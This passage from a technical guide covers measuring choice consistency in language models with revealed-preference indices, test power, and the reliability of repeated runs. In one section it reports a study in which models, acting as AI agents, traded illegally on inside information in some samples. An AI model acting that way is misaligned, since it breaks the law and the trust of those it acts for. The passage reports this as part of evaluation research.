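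| Minimum cost | 0 | 0.10 | 0.008 |

The CCEI and the minimum cost index remove the same comparison here, but the CCEI measures its size as a share of one task's budget, while the minimum cost index measures it as a share of spending across all the tasks. The money pump index is larger because it adds up the savings in both tasks. The Houtman-Maks index ignores size, so it also keeps only 1 of 2 answers in the earlier rounding error example, where the CCEI is 0.998.

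The choice of index can change who looks more consistent. Chen, Lanier and Quah scored the drinks purchases of 267 US households. Rankings by the CCEI correlated at 0.92 with rankings by Varian's index, which allows a different scaling factor for each task, but at only 0.44 with rankings by the Houtman-Maks index. Rankings of language models might be just as sensitive to the choice of index.

The mean money pump index becomes very hard to compute for large datasets, as Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues show in a comment on the 2011 article. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) averages it only over pairs of contradictory answers, which is enough to detect any violation when the tasks involve only two goods.

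The CCEI also assumes that more of a good is better, because it shrinks each budget towards buying nothing. That assumption is doubtful for 100 kg of ham. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) studies choosers with a favourite point, beyond which more is worse, and uses the Houtman-Maks index because it counts answers instead of shrinking budgets.

Units can also matter. Allen and Rehbeck (2019) found in *Measuring Rationality* that correlations between rationality scores and other information about people could change sign when they measured departures from rationality in dollars instead of percentages. The problem was milder in experimental data, and it should disappear if every budget is 100 points, because one percent is then always one point.

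### Does a CCEI of 0.8 mean 20 percent waste?

Echenique says that most empirical papers describe a consumer with a CCEI of 0.8 as wasting 20 percent of their income. He objects that "waste" implies some goal the consumer could have reached for less money. The goal can't be the utility the consumer was maximising, because no utility function fits the choices.

The goal also can't be simply to obtain the same two bundles, because in his example that wouldn't give a saving of 20 percent. Buying both at task 2's prices would have cost 1.8 points instead of 2, a saving of 10 percent. Buying each bundle at the other task's prices would have cost 1.3 points, a saving of 35 percent.

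Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, defend the index with a more careful reading, and Echenique discusses an earlier version of their paper. If the CCEI is 0.8, then for any continuous, increasing utility function, there is at least one task in which the subject could have been just as well off, according to that function, for about 20 percent less. For some of these functions, no task allows a saving of much more than 20 percent.

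The two-task example shows why. If the all-meat bundle is at least as good as the mixed one, the subject overspent in task 1, where the all-meat bundle cost half as much. If the mixed bundle is at least as good, the subject overspent in task 2, where the mixed bundle cost 20 percent less. At least one of these holds for every utility function, so the largest overspend is always at least 20 percent. Under the more favourable ranking, which puts the mixed bundle first, the subject wasted nothing in task 1, and the loss is about 10 percent of total spending, which matches the minimum cost index.

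This seems to answer the objection about meaning. Echenique himself recommends that researchers adopt Polisson and Quah's wording. He also recommends other interpretations, such as Paweł Dziewulski's, in which the index reflects an inability to tell similar bundles apart. But "20 percent in the worst task, on the most favourable utility function" is a much weaker claim than "20 percent of income".

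Interpreting the score as cost efficiency still doesn't establish what score is too low or how many tasks went wrong. Varian once suggested a threshold of 0.95 for "sentimental reasons", borrowing a familiar number from statistical significance, but acknowledged that the threshold had no real basis.

A subject can also get a perfect score without being thrifty across tasks. Polisson and Quah describe a shopper who buys one unit of each of two goods when both cost 1, and two units of each when both cost 2. The shopper satisfies GARP, although swapping the two bundles would have cut the total bill from 10 to 8. They defend this by noting that someone may want more food during a festival, even at higher prices. Thrift across tasks matters little in a budget-set test, because the subject can't carry points from one task to another.

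### Can the CCEI rank subjects?

Researchers also use the CCEI to say that one subject is more rational than another, but the cost-efficiency reading doesn't help much with that comparison. Echenique imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, with the same two conflicting sets of tastes. Each spends 90 percent of their budget on tomatoes when in a tomato mood and 90 percent on meat when in a meat mood.

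Alice and Bob each shop in ten periods with a budget of 1. In odd periods, meat costs 1/3 and tomatoes cost 1, and in even periods both cost 1/2. Alice is in a tomato mood in periods 1 to 9 and a meat mood in period 10. Bob is in a tomato mood in every odd period and a meat mood in every even one.

A meat-mood bundle from an even period would have cost 0.8 in an odd period, and a tomato-mood bundle from an odd period would have cost 0.6 in an even period. These bundles contradict each other. The contradiction appears in 5 pairs of Alice's choices and 25 pairs of Bob's, but it disappears at e = 0.8 for both of them. Echenique gives only the CCEIs, and the other scores follow from the definitions above:

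| Index | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| CCEI | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Houtman-Maks (share kept) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Money pump (mean over contradictory pairs) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Minimum cost | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The CCEI doesn't distinguish a language model that follows one rule with a single slip, like Alice, from one that keeps switching between two rules, like Bob. A single random error can lower the score as much as a lasting conflict. Echenique cites 2018 work by Opatrny in which low scores often came from a single observation. He advises researchers to report several measures, and adding the Houtman-Maks index would be enough to distinguish Alice from Bob.

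Echenique also constructs a case where the less stable shopper scores higher. There are four goods and two tasks, and in each task the shopper buys only the two goods that would be cheaper in the other task. A shopper who always splits the budget evenly between those two goods has a CCEI of about 0.42, and the distance between their spending shares in the two tasks is 1. A shopper who splits it 90 to 10 has a higher CCEI, about 0.48, even though the distance is larger, at 1.28.

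This example is less convincing than the one with Alice and Bob because it depends on how you measure distance. Echenique uses the square root of the summed squared differences in spending shares. If you add up the absolute differences instead, the two shoppers are equally unstable. He concedes that his measure is arbitrary and offers Alice and Bob as a case that doesn't depend on it.

Scores from different budget sets are even harder to compare. Echenique describes a shopper who spends 98 percent of the budget on one good in the first task and 98 percent on another good in the second. With one pair of price lists the CCEI is about 0.2, and with another there is no violation. Yet simulated random choosers would do equally well on both pairs, because the second is the first with the goods relabelled. Models should therefore face the same budget sets if their scores are to be compared, because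 matching two batteries on how random choosers perform is not enough.

### When the CCEI misses a violation

In the earlier example of an exact tie, the model bought 40 meat and 60 tomatoes in one task, then 60 meat and 40 tomatoes after the prices changed. Those answers violate GARP, but their CCEI is 1.

The minimum cost index also gives a perfect score of 0, because ignoring a tied comparison adds nothing to the index. The other two indices detect the violation. The money pump index is 0.05 (10 points out of 200), and the Houtman-Maks index keeps 1 of 2 answers.

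Chen, Lanier and Quah prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. No index can both change continuously with the answers and give a perfect score only when GARP holds. If the model had moved one point, or even a thousandth of a point, from meat to tomatoes in the second task, its answers would satisfy GARP, because that bundle would have cost slightly more than 100 points at the first prices. A continuous index must give all these answers a perfect score, so it must also give one to the tie they approach. The Houtman-Maks index gives the tie a lower score only by jumping from 1 to 0.5.

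They also show that if answers violate GARP but the CCEI still equals 1, arbitrarily small changes to the bundles would make the answers satisfy GARP. Andrews wants to use the CCEI as a training penalty, so he values its continuity, and he deals with ties through the design of the test.

His Lemma 1 is the earlier result that such cases have probability zero when prices are independent continuous draws, each answer depends only on its own task, and the model spends its whole budget. The lemma also requires budgets to be fixed or drawn independently of the prices.

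A tie occurs when the bundle chosen in one task would cost exactly the full budget in another. With two goods, the price pairs that produce a tie lie on a straight line, and a continuous random draw has zero probability of landing exactly on a line fixed in advance. Without ties, every comparison in a cycle is strict, so every cost ratio in it is below 1. The CCEI can't exceed the largest of those ratios, so it is also below 1.

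Rounded prices still allow a few ties. If an experimenter draws returns to two decimals, as in the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, about three or four of the 300 task pairs will have the same return on meat. If the model spends everything on meat in one of those tasks, its bundle costs exactly the full budget in the other. Andrews also suggests that a second model could propose budget sets in response to earlier answers, but the prices would then no longer be independent of those answers.

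Repeating a budget set also breaks independence, but the ties between replicates are harmless. The same options are affordable in both replicates, so any cycle that passes through both still exists without the tie. For other ties, the simplest safeguard is to report whether each run passes GARP alongside its CCEI, since the GARP check detects every violation that the CCEI misses because of a tie.

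## How to check that the test could have failed

A perfect score means little if almost any answers would have earned one. Suppose meat costs 1 point and tomatoes cost 2 in every task, and only the budget changes, from 100 points to 150 to 200. A bundle that uses up a larger budget always costs too much for a smaller one, so no two answers can contradict each other. Even a model that divides all its points at random gets a CCEI of 1.

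The *power* of a battery is the probability that it detects a violation when choices follow a stated incoherent or random rule. A battery whose prices never change has no power against any rule that spends the whole budget. An experimenter can usually calculate power from the budgets alone, before running the test.

### The power of two tasks

Take the example from the start, where meat costs 1 and tomatoes cost 2, and then the prices swap. Let s be the share of the 100 points that the model spends on the more expensive food. The swap halves the price of that food and doubles the price of the other, so in the other task the same bundle would cost

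100 × (s/2 + 2(1 − s)) = 200 − 150s points.

A bundle would cost less than 100 in the other task if s, the share of the budget spent on the more expensive food, is more than two thirds. Leaving aside exact ties, the answers violate GARP only if this is true of both bundles. At exactly two thirds, the model buys equal amounts of both foods, which is where the budget lines cross.

If a random chooser is equally likely to pick any value of s, its s exceeds two thirds in a given task with probability 1/3 and in both tasks with probability 1/9. A chooser fails only if s exceeds two thirds in both tasks, so eight out of nine random choosers pass.

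Random choosers fail the test more often when the two prices are more similar. If the more expensive food costs k times as much as the other, the threshold is k/(k + 1) and random choosers fail with probability 1/(k + 1)². This probability is 4 percent when k is 4 and 23 percent when k is 1.1. But similar prices limit how badly anyone can fail, because the lowest possible CCEI for the pair is 1/k, or 0.91 when k is 1.1.

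Adding tasks raises power quickly. If a random chooser answers each of the two tasks n times, it fails when at least one answer to each task exceeds two thirds. The probability of this is (1 − (2/3)ⁿ)²:

| Tasks in total | Random choosers that fail |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% |
| 4 | 30.9% |
| 10 | 75.4% |
| 20 | 96.6% |
| 24 | 98.5% |

### Simulated random choosers

With many different prices, the exact probability is hard to work out by hand, so researchers simulate it. *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) traces the idea to Becker, who considered consumers choosing at random on their budget lines in 1962. In 1987 Bronars used uniformly random choices to find out how often a test would detect violations. A program picks a random point on each budget line, checks the whole set of answers against GARP, and repeats this thousands of times:

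Bronars power = simulated choosers that violate GARP / all simulated choosers.

The figure was 99.9 percent on the battery that Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their appendix also implies that random choosers had an average CCEI of about 0.72. A model that scored 0.72 on this battery would therefore have done no better than chance, even though its choices might look fairly consistent.

Wang and colleagues simulated 100 random choosers, which scored significantly lower than all four newer models. A sample of 100 is large enough to compare average scores but too small to measure the test's power precisely when it is high. Even if all 100 fail, the true pass rate for random choosers could be about 3 percent.

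The simulated choosers should face the same test as the model. If the model picks from 11 listed bundles, so should they, and if the experimenter allows the model small errors, the same allowance should apply to them. On one short test in *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020), a study of whether people treat several decisions separately or as one combined problem, random choices pass 9 percent of the time when no errors are allowed, 26 percent with one error and 41 percent with two.

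### More realistic benchmarks

Few real subjects choose uniformly at random, so outperforming a uniformly random chooser may be too easy. James Andreoni and John Miller instead resampled real subjects' choices, combining answers from different people into synthetic subjects and counting how many violated GARP. If people have different tastes, most of the synthetic subjects should violate it.

Chen and colleagues built 10,000 synthetic subjects in this way:

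| Goods | Mixtures of people that fail | Mixtures of the model's runs that fail | Actual runs of the model that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 95.4% | 7.9% | 5% |
| Payments today and in a month | 96.6% | 26.3% | 11% |
| Payments to self and a stranger | 99.8% | 26.0% | 19% |
| Meat and tomatoes | 99.8% | 8.5% | 8% |

The model's mixtures had low failure rates because its runs were very alike. Weak budgets don't explain the result, since nearly all the mixtures of people failed on similar budgets. With meat and tomatoes, answers taken from different conversations were almost as consistent as answers from a single one. It seems more likely that the runs shared one rule than that the model only copied its earlier answers within each conversation. Copying could have made each conversation consistent in a different way, and mixing them would then have produced many more violations.

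Another benchmark shuffles a subject's own answers by randomly reassigning the budget shares they chose in each task to other tasks, then recalculating the CCEI. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffled versions score higher than the original, the subject counts as an approximate utility maximiser. Chen and colleagues applied this test, developed by Cherchye and colleagues, in their 2025 study of 1,055 supermarket customers. The customers' average CCEI was 0.941 in 22 investment tasks and 0.946 in two years of meat and vegetable purchases, but 77 percent counted as approximate maximisers in the investment tasks and 23 percent in the supermarket.

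The uniform benchmark did not reveal this difference. Only 1.5 percent of the simulated scores for the investment tasks and 6.2 percent of those for the supermarket tasks exceeded 0.9, so both tests appeared to have plenty of power. An experimenter should therefore report more than one benchmark, especially if the model's spending shares vary little.

### Predictive success

Power describes the battery, while the pass rate describes the subjects. *Predictive success*, a measure that Selten proposed in 1991 and Beatty and Crawford applied to consumer choice in 2011, combines them:

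predictive success = subjects' pass rate − random choosers' pass rate.

Predictive success is the subjects' pass rate minus the pass rate of random choosers. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the subjects pass as often as random choosers. On the two-task battery, random choosers pass 8/9 of the time, so a model that always passes scores only 1 − 8/9 = 0.11. On Chen and colleagues' battery, random choosers almost never pass, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's predictive success (0.81 to 0.95) nearly equals its pass rate.

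A similar measure, the Selten score, works with the CCEI of a single subject:

Selten score = subject's CCEI − average CCEI of random choosers on the same budgets.

Subtracting the random choosers' average score from each subject's score is useful when subjects face different budgets. Across the four pairs of goods, this difference averaged between 0.27 and 0.28 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and between 0.24 and 0.27 for people. Random choosers average 0.72 and the maximum score is 1, so the difference could not have been much more than 0.28.

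### What happens with more goods

It seems natural to make a battery harder by adding goods. Andrews suggests that GARP may have more bite in settings richer than two goods and a few budgets. But Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that adding goods alone eventually has the opposite effect. If the number of tasks stays fixed, the share of random choosers that pass GARP approaches 100 percent exponentially fast:

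share that passes ≥ 1 − C × e^(−cK),

where K is the number of goods, C depends on the number of tasks, and c depends on the prices. The proof assumes that relative prices stay within fixed limits and keep varying between goods as K grows.

Extending the two-task example shows why. Suppose half the goods cost 1 point each and the other half cost 2 in the first task, and the prices swap in the second. A violation still requires spending more than two thirds of the budget on the expensive half in both tasks. A random chooser that divides its points among many goods usually spends similar amounts on the two halves, just as a long series of coin flips usually comes out near half heads.

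| Goods | Random choosers that fail the two tasks |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% |
| 4 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 2.1% |
| 20 | 0.4% |

Longer cycles become rare too. Crawford and Tian show that every cycle contains at least one comparison that requires similarly lopsided spending.

They also ran simulations with prices that vary about as much as those in US grocery data. With 10 tasks, more than 90 percent of random choosers pass once there are 9 goods. Doubling the number of tasks only raises that threshold to 13 goods, and even with 50 tasks, 95 percent pass by 20 goods. Reducing price variation helps more than adding tasks. With 25 tasks, halving the spread of log prices raises the 90 percent threshold from 14 goods to 42.

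One of their simulations is close to the GPT-3.5 Turbo battery. It uses 25 tasks and draws prices by a similar rule, taken from a 2014 experiment by Choi and colleagues. When the simulation includes 20 goods, 60 percent of random choosers pass, compared with 0.1 percent on the two-good battery.

Andrews is still right if "richer" means more budgets. The theorem is also a limit result, so it doesn't imply that every extra good lowers power. A third good is needed to detect cycles that don't appear in any pair of answers, and in a battery of 25 tasks it probably lowers power only slightly. An experimenter can check this by rerunning the simulation.

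The result also depends on how the random chooser allocates its points. Suppose it puts them all on one good, picked at random each time. In the two-task example above, it picks from the expensive half both times with probability 1/4, whether there are 2 goods or 20. If a language model tends to concentrate its spending when its choices are incoherent, a battery with many goods may detect this more often than the uniform benchmark suggests.

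Crawford and Tian consider two ways to restore the test's power. One is to divide the goods into groups and require consistency within each group as well as overall. With 24 goods and 10 tasks, nearly all random choosers pass ordinary GARP, but at most 7 percent pass if there are six groups of four. But a model could then fail because its taste for one group depends on what it buys from another, which isn't irrational.

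The other approach is to adapt each new budget to the previous answer, so that the last bundle chosen is exactly affordable. In simulations with 20 tasks and 10 goods, this backfired by making the test easier to pass at random. 97 percent of random choosers passed, compared with 77 percent when the budgets were drawn in advance. The adaptive design also creates exact ties, which can keep a violation from lowering the CCEI.

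### Simple rules that always pass

Even a battery with 99.9 percent power against random choosers has no power against a simple rule that maximises a utility function. One such rule is to spend half the points on each good. Another is to spend everything on the cheaper good, which maximises the total number of units. A model can follow either rule without knowing what the goods are, and both rules pass GARP on any two-good battery.

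People use rules like this too. In the 2025 study, Chen and colleagues identified "middle choosers", who picked options near the middle when the two prices were similar. Of those who did this in the investment tasks, 45 percent also did it when dividing money with a stranger, compared with 20 percent of the others. Chen and colleagues think people were probably responding to the similar layout of the tasks.

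A model that follows such a rule genuinely passes the test, but its score may not generalise to other forms of choice. A numerical rule may not apply to a choice presented without numbers, whereas a model that considers the goods might still choose coherently.

### Why the demand check misses them

Chen and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses to prices showed *downward-sloping demand*. For each run, they calculated the rank correlation between ln(x₁/x₂) and ln(p₁/p₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities and p₁ and p₂ the prices. A correlation of −1 means the relative quantity falls every time the relative price rises.

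A model that follows the half-and-half rule scores exactly −1. It buys 50/p₁ units of one good and 50/p₂ of the other, so x₁/x₂ = p₂/p₁. The quantities respond perfectly to prices, even though the model spends 50 on each good whatever the prices are.

The check is also unreliable for extreme choices. The logarithm is undefined if the model buys none of a good, so Chen and colleagues adjusted such answers by 0.1 percent of the budget. If the adjustment moves 0.1 percent of spending to the good the model didn't buy, a model that spends its whole budget on meat in every task also scores −1.

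Zero is also the wrong baseline for the correlation between price and quantity. A subject that picks its spending shares at random, regardless of price, still gets fewer units of whatever costs more. With prices drawn as in this experiment, random spending gives a correlation of roughly −0.4 on average.

| Subject or rule | Correlation | Curvature ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Half the points on each good | −1 | 0 |
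| Everything on the cheaper good | −1, with the adjustment | 1 |
| Points in proportion to the two returns | −1 | 0.5 |
| Equal quantities of both goods | undefined | −∞ |
| Random spending | about −0.4 | none |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −0.951 to −0.992 | 0.47 to 0.52 |
| People | −0.673 to −0.826 | 0.33 to 0.98 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's correlations rule out random spending and a habit of buying equal quantities, but they can't distinguish between the three rules at the top of the table.

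The curvature estimates help more. They are far from both 0 (half the budget spent on each good) and 1 (everything spent on the cheaper good), so neither rule describes the model's typical choices. An average near 0.5 could also come from a mix of runs that each followed one of the two rules, but the estimates for individual runs cluster near 0.5 too, with standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.07.

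Splitting points in proportion to the two returns remains a good candidate for the rule the model followed. The pooled estimates differ from 0.5 by at least four standard errors, so the model didn't follow this rule exactly in every task, but it may have followed it approximately.

Looking directly at spending shares is a better check for indifference to prices. A chooser that always splits its budget in half has the same shares in every task, so every shuffled version scores the same as the original. The shuffling test would reveal this as long as the program counts shuffled versions that tie with the original.

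### Choosing budgets that separate rules from preferences

To separate a numerical rule from a considered preference, the experimenter needs tasks in which they lead to different answers. One way is to choose goods whose best combination is obvious. Suppose a glue needs equal weights of resin and hardener, and that resin costs 1 point per gram and hardener costs 4. In another task, two shops sell identical rice at the same two prices. With 100 points, the rules produce:

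| Rule | Usable glue | Rice |
|---|---|---|
| Half the points on each good | 25 g | 62.5 g |
| Points in proportion to the two returns | 10 g | 85 g |
| Everything on the cheaper good | 0 g | 100 g |
| Equal quantities of both goods | 40 g | 40 g |

A buyer who wants as much glue and rice as possible would get 40 g of glue and 100 g of rice, and none of the four rules gets both amounts. GARP can't detect this because every rule passes it within each pair of goods, so the experimenter has to compare the answers directly.

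Investment tasks can keep prices fixed and change the odds. If asset A's chance of paying out rises from 50 to 80 percent, a sensible investor should usually buy more of it, but all four rules give the same answer as before. Tasks can also vary the size of the budget. The rules divide 300 points in the same proportions as 100, while someone sharing money with a stranger might first keep enough for themselves and give away more of the rest. Budgets that differ only in size add no power, so these tasks should supplement those with crossing budget lines.

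Researchers can write each rule as a short program and run it on the proposed budgets before testing the model. If the prices are 1 and 1.1, the half-and-half rule puts 50 points on the cheaper good and the proportional rule puts about 52 on it, a gap that rounding could hide. If the prices are 1 and 4, the figures are 50 and 80. But a pair of tasks with prices of 1 and 4, swapped in the second task, catches only 4 percent of random choosers, compared with 23 percent for prices of 1 and 1.1. A good battery therefore needs some tasks with similar prices, to catch random choices, and some with very different prices, to identify the rule.

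## How to repeat the test and judge its reliability

A battery can have excellent power and still give an unstable score. If one model scores 0.97 and another 0.98, the second may be more consistent, or it may just have had a lucky run. Finding out means repeating the test, and an experimenter can repeat four different things:

| What the experimenter repeats | What changes | What the variation reveals |
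|---|---|---|
| One task, in a fresh context | Only the random draw of tokens | How settled the model's answer to that budget set is |
| The whole battery | The draw, and the prices if they are new | How much the score varies between runs |
| The battery in a parallel form | The wording or order, with the same budget sets | How much the score depends on presentation |
| The battery on a later version | The model | How long the finding lasts |

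Repeating one task is not a substitute for repeating the whole battery, because the variation in one choice doesn't show how much the score varies. A model could spend 50 points on meat in one run and 80 in the next, and still score 1 both times if it follows one rule within each run. But moving a single point from one food to the other can also turn a pass into a fail.

Psychologists call the stability of scores when a test is repeated *test-retest reliability*, and agreement between reworded versions *parallel-forms reliability*. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) applies both terms to language models, along with *internal consistency*, the agreement between different indicators of one trait. Researchers often estimate internal consistency by splitting a test into halves. This method suits a questionnaire better than a budget battery, because it misses any contradiction between answers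 in different halves. Splitting 25 tasks into groups of 12 and 13, for example, leaves only 144 of the 300 pairs of answers to compare.

Repeating the test on a later version matters because providers sometimes update a model without announcing it. A new version can also give less repeatable results than the old one. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) tests how consistently language models classify a user's state. One group of measures was very stable from run to run in Gemini 2.0 Flash but much less stable in its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A new version may therefore need more runs than the old one.

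### One conversation or many

Chen and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 Turbo the 25 tasks without interruption, partly to reduce the variance in its responses. Keeping the tasks in one conversation may well reduce the variance, but some of what it removes could be the inconsistency that the test is meant to measure.

Echenique's example of two shoppers, Alice and Bob, shows how much session structure could change a model's score. They shop in ten periods, and their tomato-mood choices in odd periods contradict their meat-mood choices in even ones. Suppose a model is equally likely to start a conversation in either mood. If all ten tasks share one conversation and the model imitates its first answer, it stays in one mood and its CCEI is always 1. If each task starts a new conversation, the model has an independent, equal chance of being in either mood each time. Its CCEI falls to 0.8 if it is in the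 tomato mood in at least one of the five odd periods and in the meat mood in at least one of the five even periods. The probability of this is (1 − 1/32)², or about 94 percent.

GPT-3.5 Turbo probably didn't behave like this, since answers mixed from different conversations were almost as consistent as answers from a single one, at least with meat and tomatoes. For newer models, the best evidence comes from tasks that don't involve budgets. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards a particular behaviour. They then measured the behaviour with a card game about risk, a test of whether the model gives in to a group, a test of whether its stated confidence is honest, and a word-sorting test of implicit bias.

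When the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation, models that expressed an intention often acted on it. In separate conversations, only 2 of the 11 models still had a clearly positive correlation between what they reported and what they did. The correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.65 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and rose from 0.38 to 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B. The largest drop was in Qwen 235B, from 0.72 to −0.14. The count of 2 in 11 slightly overstates the effect of separating the conversations, because two of the other nine models, Phi-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had no positive correlation in the shared conversation either. Llama's result also shows that a shared conversation doesn't always increase agreement.

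A second comparison is more relevant to budget tests because it leaves the questionnaires aside. Kocielnik and colleagues correlated each model's behaviour in the shared conversations with its behaviour in the separate ones, across matched settings:

| Task | Correlation of behaviour between session types |
|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.98 |
| Honest confidence | 0.45 |
| Card game about risk | 0.41 |
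| Giving in to a group | −0.02 |

The effect of earlier text depends heavily on the task. Of the four tasks, the card game is the most similar to dividing points between risky assets, but it is still different, so 0.41 is only weak evidence of what the result would be in a budget test.

An experimenter can measure how much a shared conversation affects the score by running the same battery once in a single conversation and once with each task in a separate conversation, then comparing the two scores. When tasks share a conversation, shuffling them for each run helps, because otherwise the same opening task may influence the later choices in every run.

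Fresh contexts also let the experimenter recombine answers, since no answer depends on another. Ten replicates of each of 25 tasks make 10²⁵ possible batteries with one answer per task, and averaging over a large sample of these gives a steadier score than the ten original runs. But these batteries all draw on the same 250 answers, so they can't be counted as separate evidence.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't replace repetition

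Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 0 in their main condition and describe the resulting answers as deterministic. If that were strictly true, sending the same prompt twice would be pointless.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, provide good evidence that setting the temperature to 0 does not make a model deterministic. They gave seven models a scenario in which an AI agent can trade illegally on inside information, and sampled each model 300 times at each temperature. A deterministic model would break the rules in all of its samples or none, but at temperature 0, DeepSeek V3.1 broke them in 5.3 percent of samples and Qwen3 235B in 1.7 percent.

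Across six repeated runs of 300 samples each, the violation rate varied by 3 to 10 percentage points at a fixed temperature, and lowering the temperature did not reduce this variation. If the figure means the gap between the highest and lowest run, it is about what chance would produce. With a true rate of 30 percent, six runs of 300 independent draws would typically span about 7 points, so there may be no extra source of instability. More importantly, the answers still behaved like random draws at temperature 0.

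A model that repeats the same answer at temperature 0 may still give another almost as often at temperature 1, because temperature 0 shows only its most likely answer. Libert and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.1's violation rate rose from 5.3 percent at temperature 0 to 53.3 percent at 0.6. A test at temperature 0 may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves when people use it at a higher temperature.

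GPT-3.5 Turbo's valid answers were about equally consistent at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, but at higher temperatures Chen and colleagues' estimates of ρ, the model's readiness to switch to the cheaper good, varied more from run to run for all four pairs of goods. One would expect this if the model settled on a different version of a rule in each conversation and then kept to it, but the experiment can't confirm that because it had no fresh-context condition.

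### Calculating reliability

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. Let σ_B be the standard deviation of the models' long-run average scores, and σ_R the standard deviation between runs of the same model. If the experimenter averages k independent runs of each model, the variance due to runs shrinks to σ_R²/k, so

reliability = σ_B² / (σ_B² + σ_R²/k).

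Suppose the models' long-run average scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, and scores from runs of the same model have a standard deviation of 0.02. With one run per model, reliability is 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.0004) = 0.2, so four fifths of the variance in the scores is due to chance. Averaging 16 runs per model reduces the chance variance from 0.0004 to 0.000025 and raises reliability to 0.8.

| Runs of each model | Reliability |
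|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.80 |
| 36 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.96 |

If two models' long-run averages are 0.01 apart and the errors follow a bell curve, a single run of each ranks the better model first 64 percent of the time. Averaging 16 runs of each raises this to 92 percent.

In practice nobody knows σ_B and σ_R in advance, so researchers estimate reliability from the data with an *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC). *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), which tested nine models five times each in English and Chinese, uses this version:

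ICC = (MS_R − MS_E) / (MS_R + (k − 1) × MS_E).

In a budget test, MS_R would be k times the variance of the models' average scores, and MS_E would be the variance that remains between runs of the same model. With five runs and the standard deviations above, MS_R should be about 0.0009 and MS_E about 0.0004. The reliability of a single run, measured by the ICC, is then 0.0005/0.0025 = 0.2.

An ICC is easy to misread because the same formula can compare different things. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures* also calculates it separately for each model, across the traits the tests measure. A high value then means that the model's profile of traits stays similar when the tests are repeated, which could be true even if all nine models had the same profile.

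Reliability also depends on whether the figure is for one run or an average of several. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* reports single-run ICCs of 0.93 to 0.99 for several of its measures, and more than 0.999 for averages of four runs. If r is the reliability of one run, the reliability of an average of k runs is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Averaging four runs would raise 0.93 to 0.98 and 0.99 to 0.998, so the figures above 0.999 presumably come from measures with single-run ICCs above 0.99. Averaging doesn't make any single conversation more consistent, and a user normally has only one conversation.

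Even in a study of one model, the run-to-run standard deviation provides a baseline for judging the size of other changes. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a political test four times in each language and compared the shifts between languages with the variation between runs. Four runs give only a rough estimate, though. If scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from about half to nearly four times the estimate. With 16 runs, the range narrows to between 0.74 and 1.55 times the estimate.

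### Why more runs can't fix the wording

So far every run has used the same prompt. If a different but equivalent prompt would have put the models in a different order, repeating the original prompt will never reveal it. Let σ_F be the standard deviation that wording adds to a model's score. Only effects that differ between models count here, because a wording that lowers every score equally leaves the ranking alone. With f parallel forms and k runs of each,

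reliability = σ_B² / (σ_B² + σ_F²/f + σ_R²/(f × k)).

The number of runs, k, doesn't appear in the wording term. If σ_F is also 0.02, the formula gives:

| Design | Total runs of each model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 form, 1 run | 1 | 0.11 |
| 1 form, 16 runs | 16 | 0.19 |
| 1 form, 1,000 runs | 1,000 | 0.20 |
| 4 forms, 4 runs of each | 16 | 0.44 |
| 16 forms, 1 run of each | 16 | 0.67 |

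Sixteen runs on 16 different forms give a far more reliable estimate than a thousand runs on one form. The assumed 0.02 isn't extreme, since a single change in how Chen and colleagues quoted prices lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score in the risk tasks by about 0.1.

With a single run of each form, the experimenter can't tell whether two forms differ because of wording or chance. Two runs on each of eight forms would lower reliability to 0.57 but let the experimenter estimate both effects. Libert and colleagues separated them by giving models five paraphrases of the same dilemma, 100 times each, and calculating the variance between the five rates. Even if wording had no effect, the rates would differ by chance, with a variance of p(1 − p)/100 for an overall rate of p. They subtracted this from the observed variance and treated the remainder as the effect of wording, setting it to zero if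 it was negative.

The same subtraction works for CCEI scores. Suppose an experimenter runs one model 16 times on each form, and the variance between the forms' average scores is 0.000425. If scores on the same form have a standard deviation of 0.02 across runs, this variation accounts for 0.0004/16 = 0.000025 of the variance between forms. Subtracting it leaves 0.0004, which gives a standard deviation of 0.02 for wording.

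### The ceiling problem

If nearly every model scores close to 1, the models hardly differ in score. Suppose the standard deviation between runs of the same model is 0.002, a tenth of that in the earlier example, but the models' long-run averages have a standard deviation of only 0.0005. The reliability of one run is then 0.06, lower than before, even though each score is much more accurate.

People's coherence scores are not very reliable when the test is repeated. *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 148 people divided money between themselves and a friend in 40 budget tasks. Each person did the tasks in three layouts and then did all three again. For the CCEI, the ICC was between 0.43 and 0.52 across two attempts at the same layout, and about 0.4 across different layouts. By the study's scale,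 values below 0.5 are poor and good reliability starts at 0.75. Five earlier datasets gave similar or worse results, from 0.18 to 0.50.

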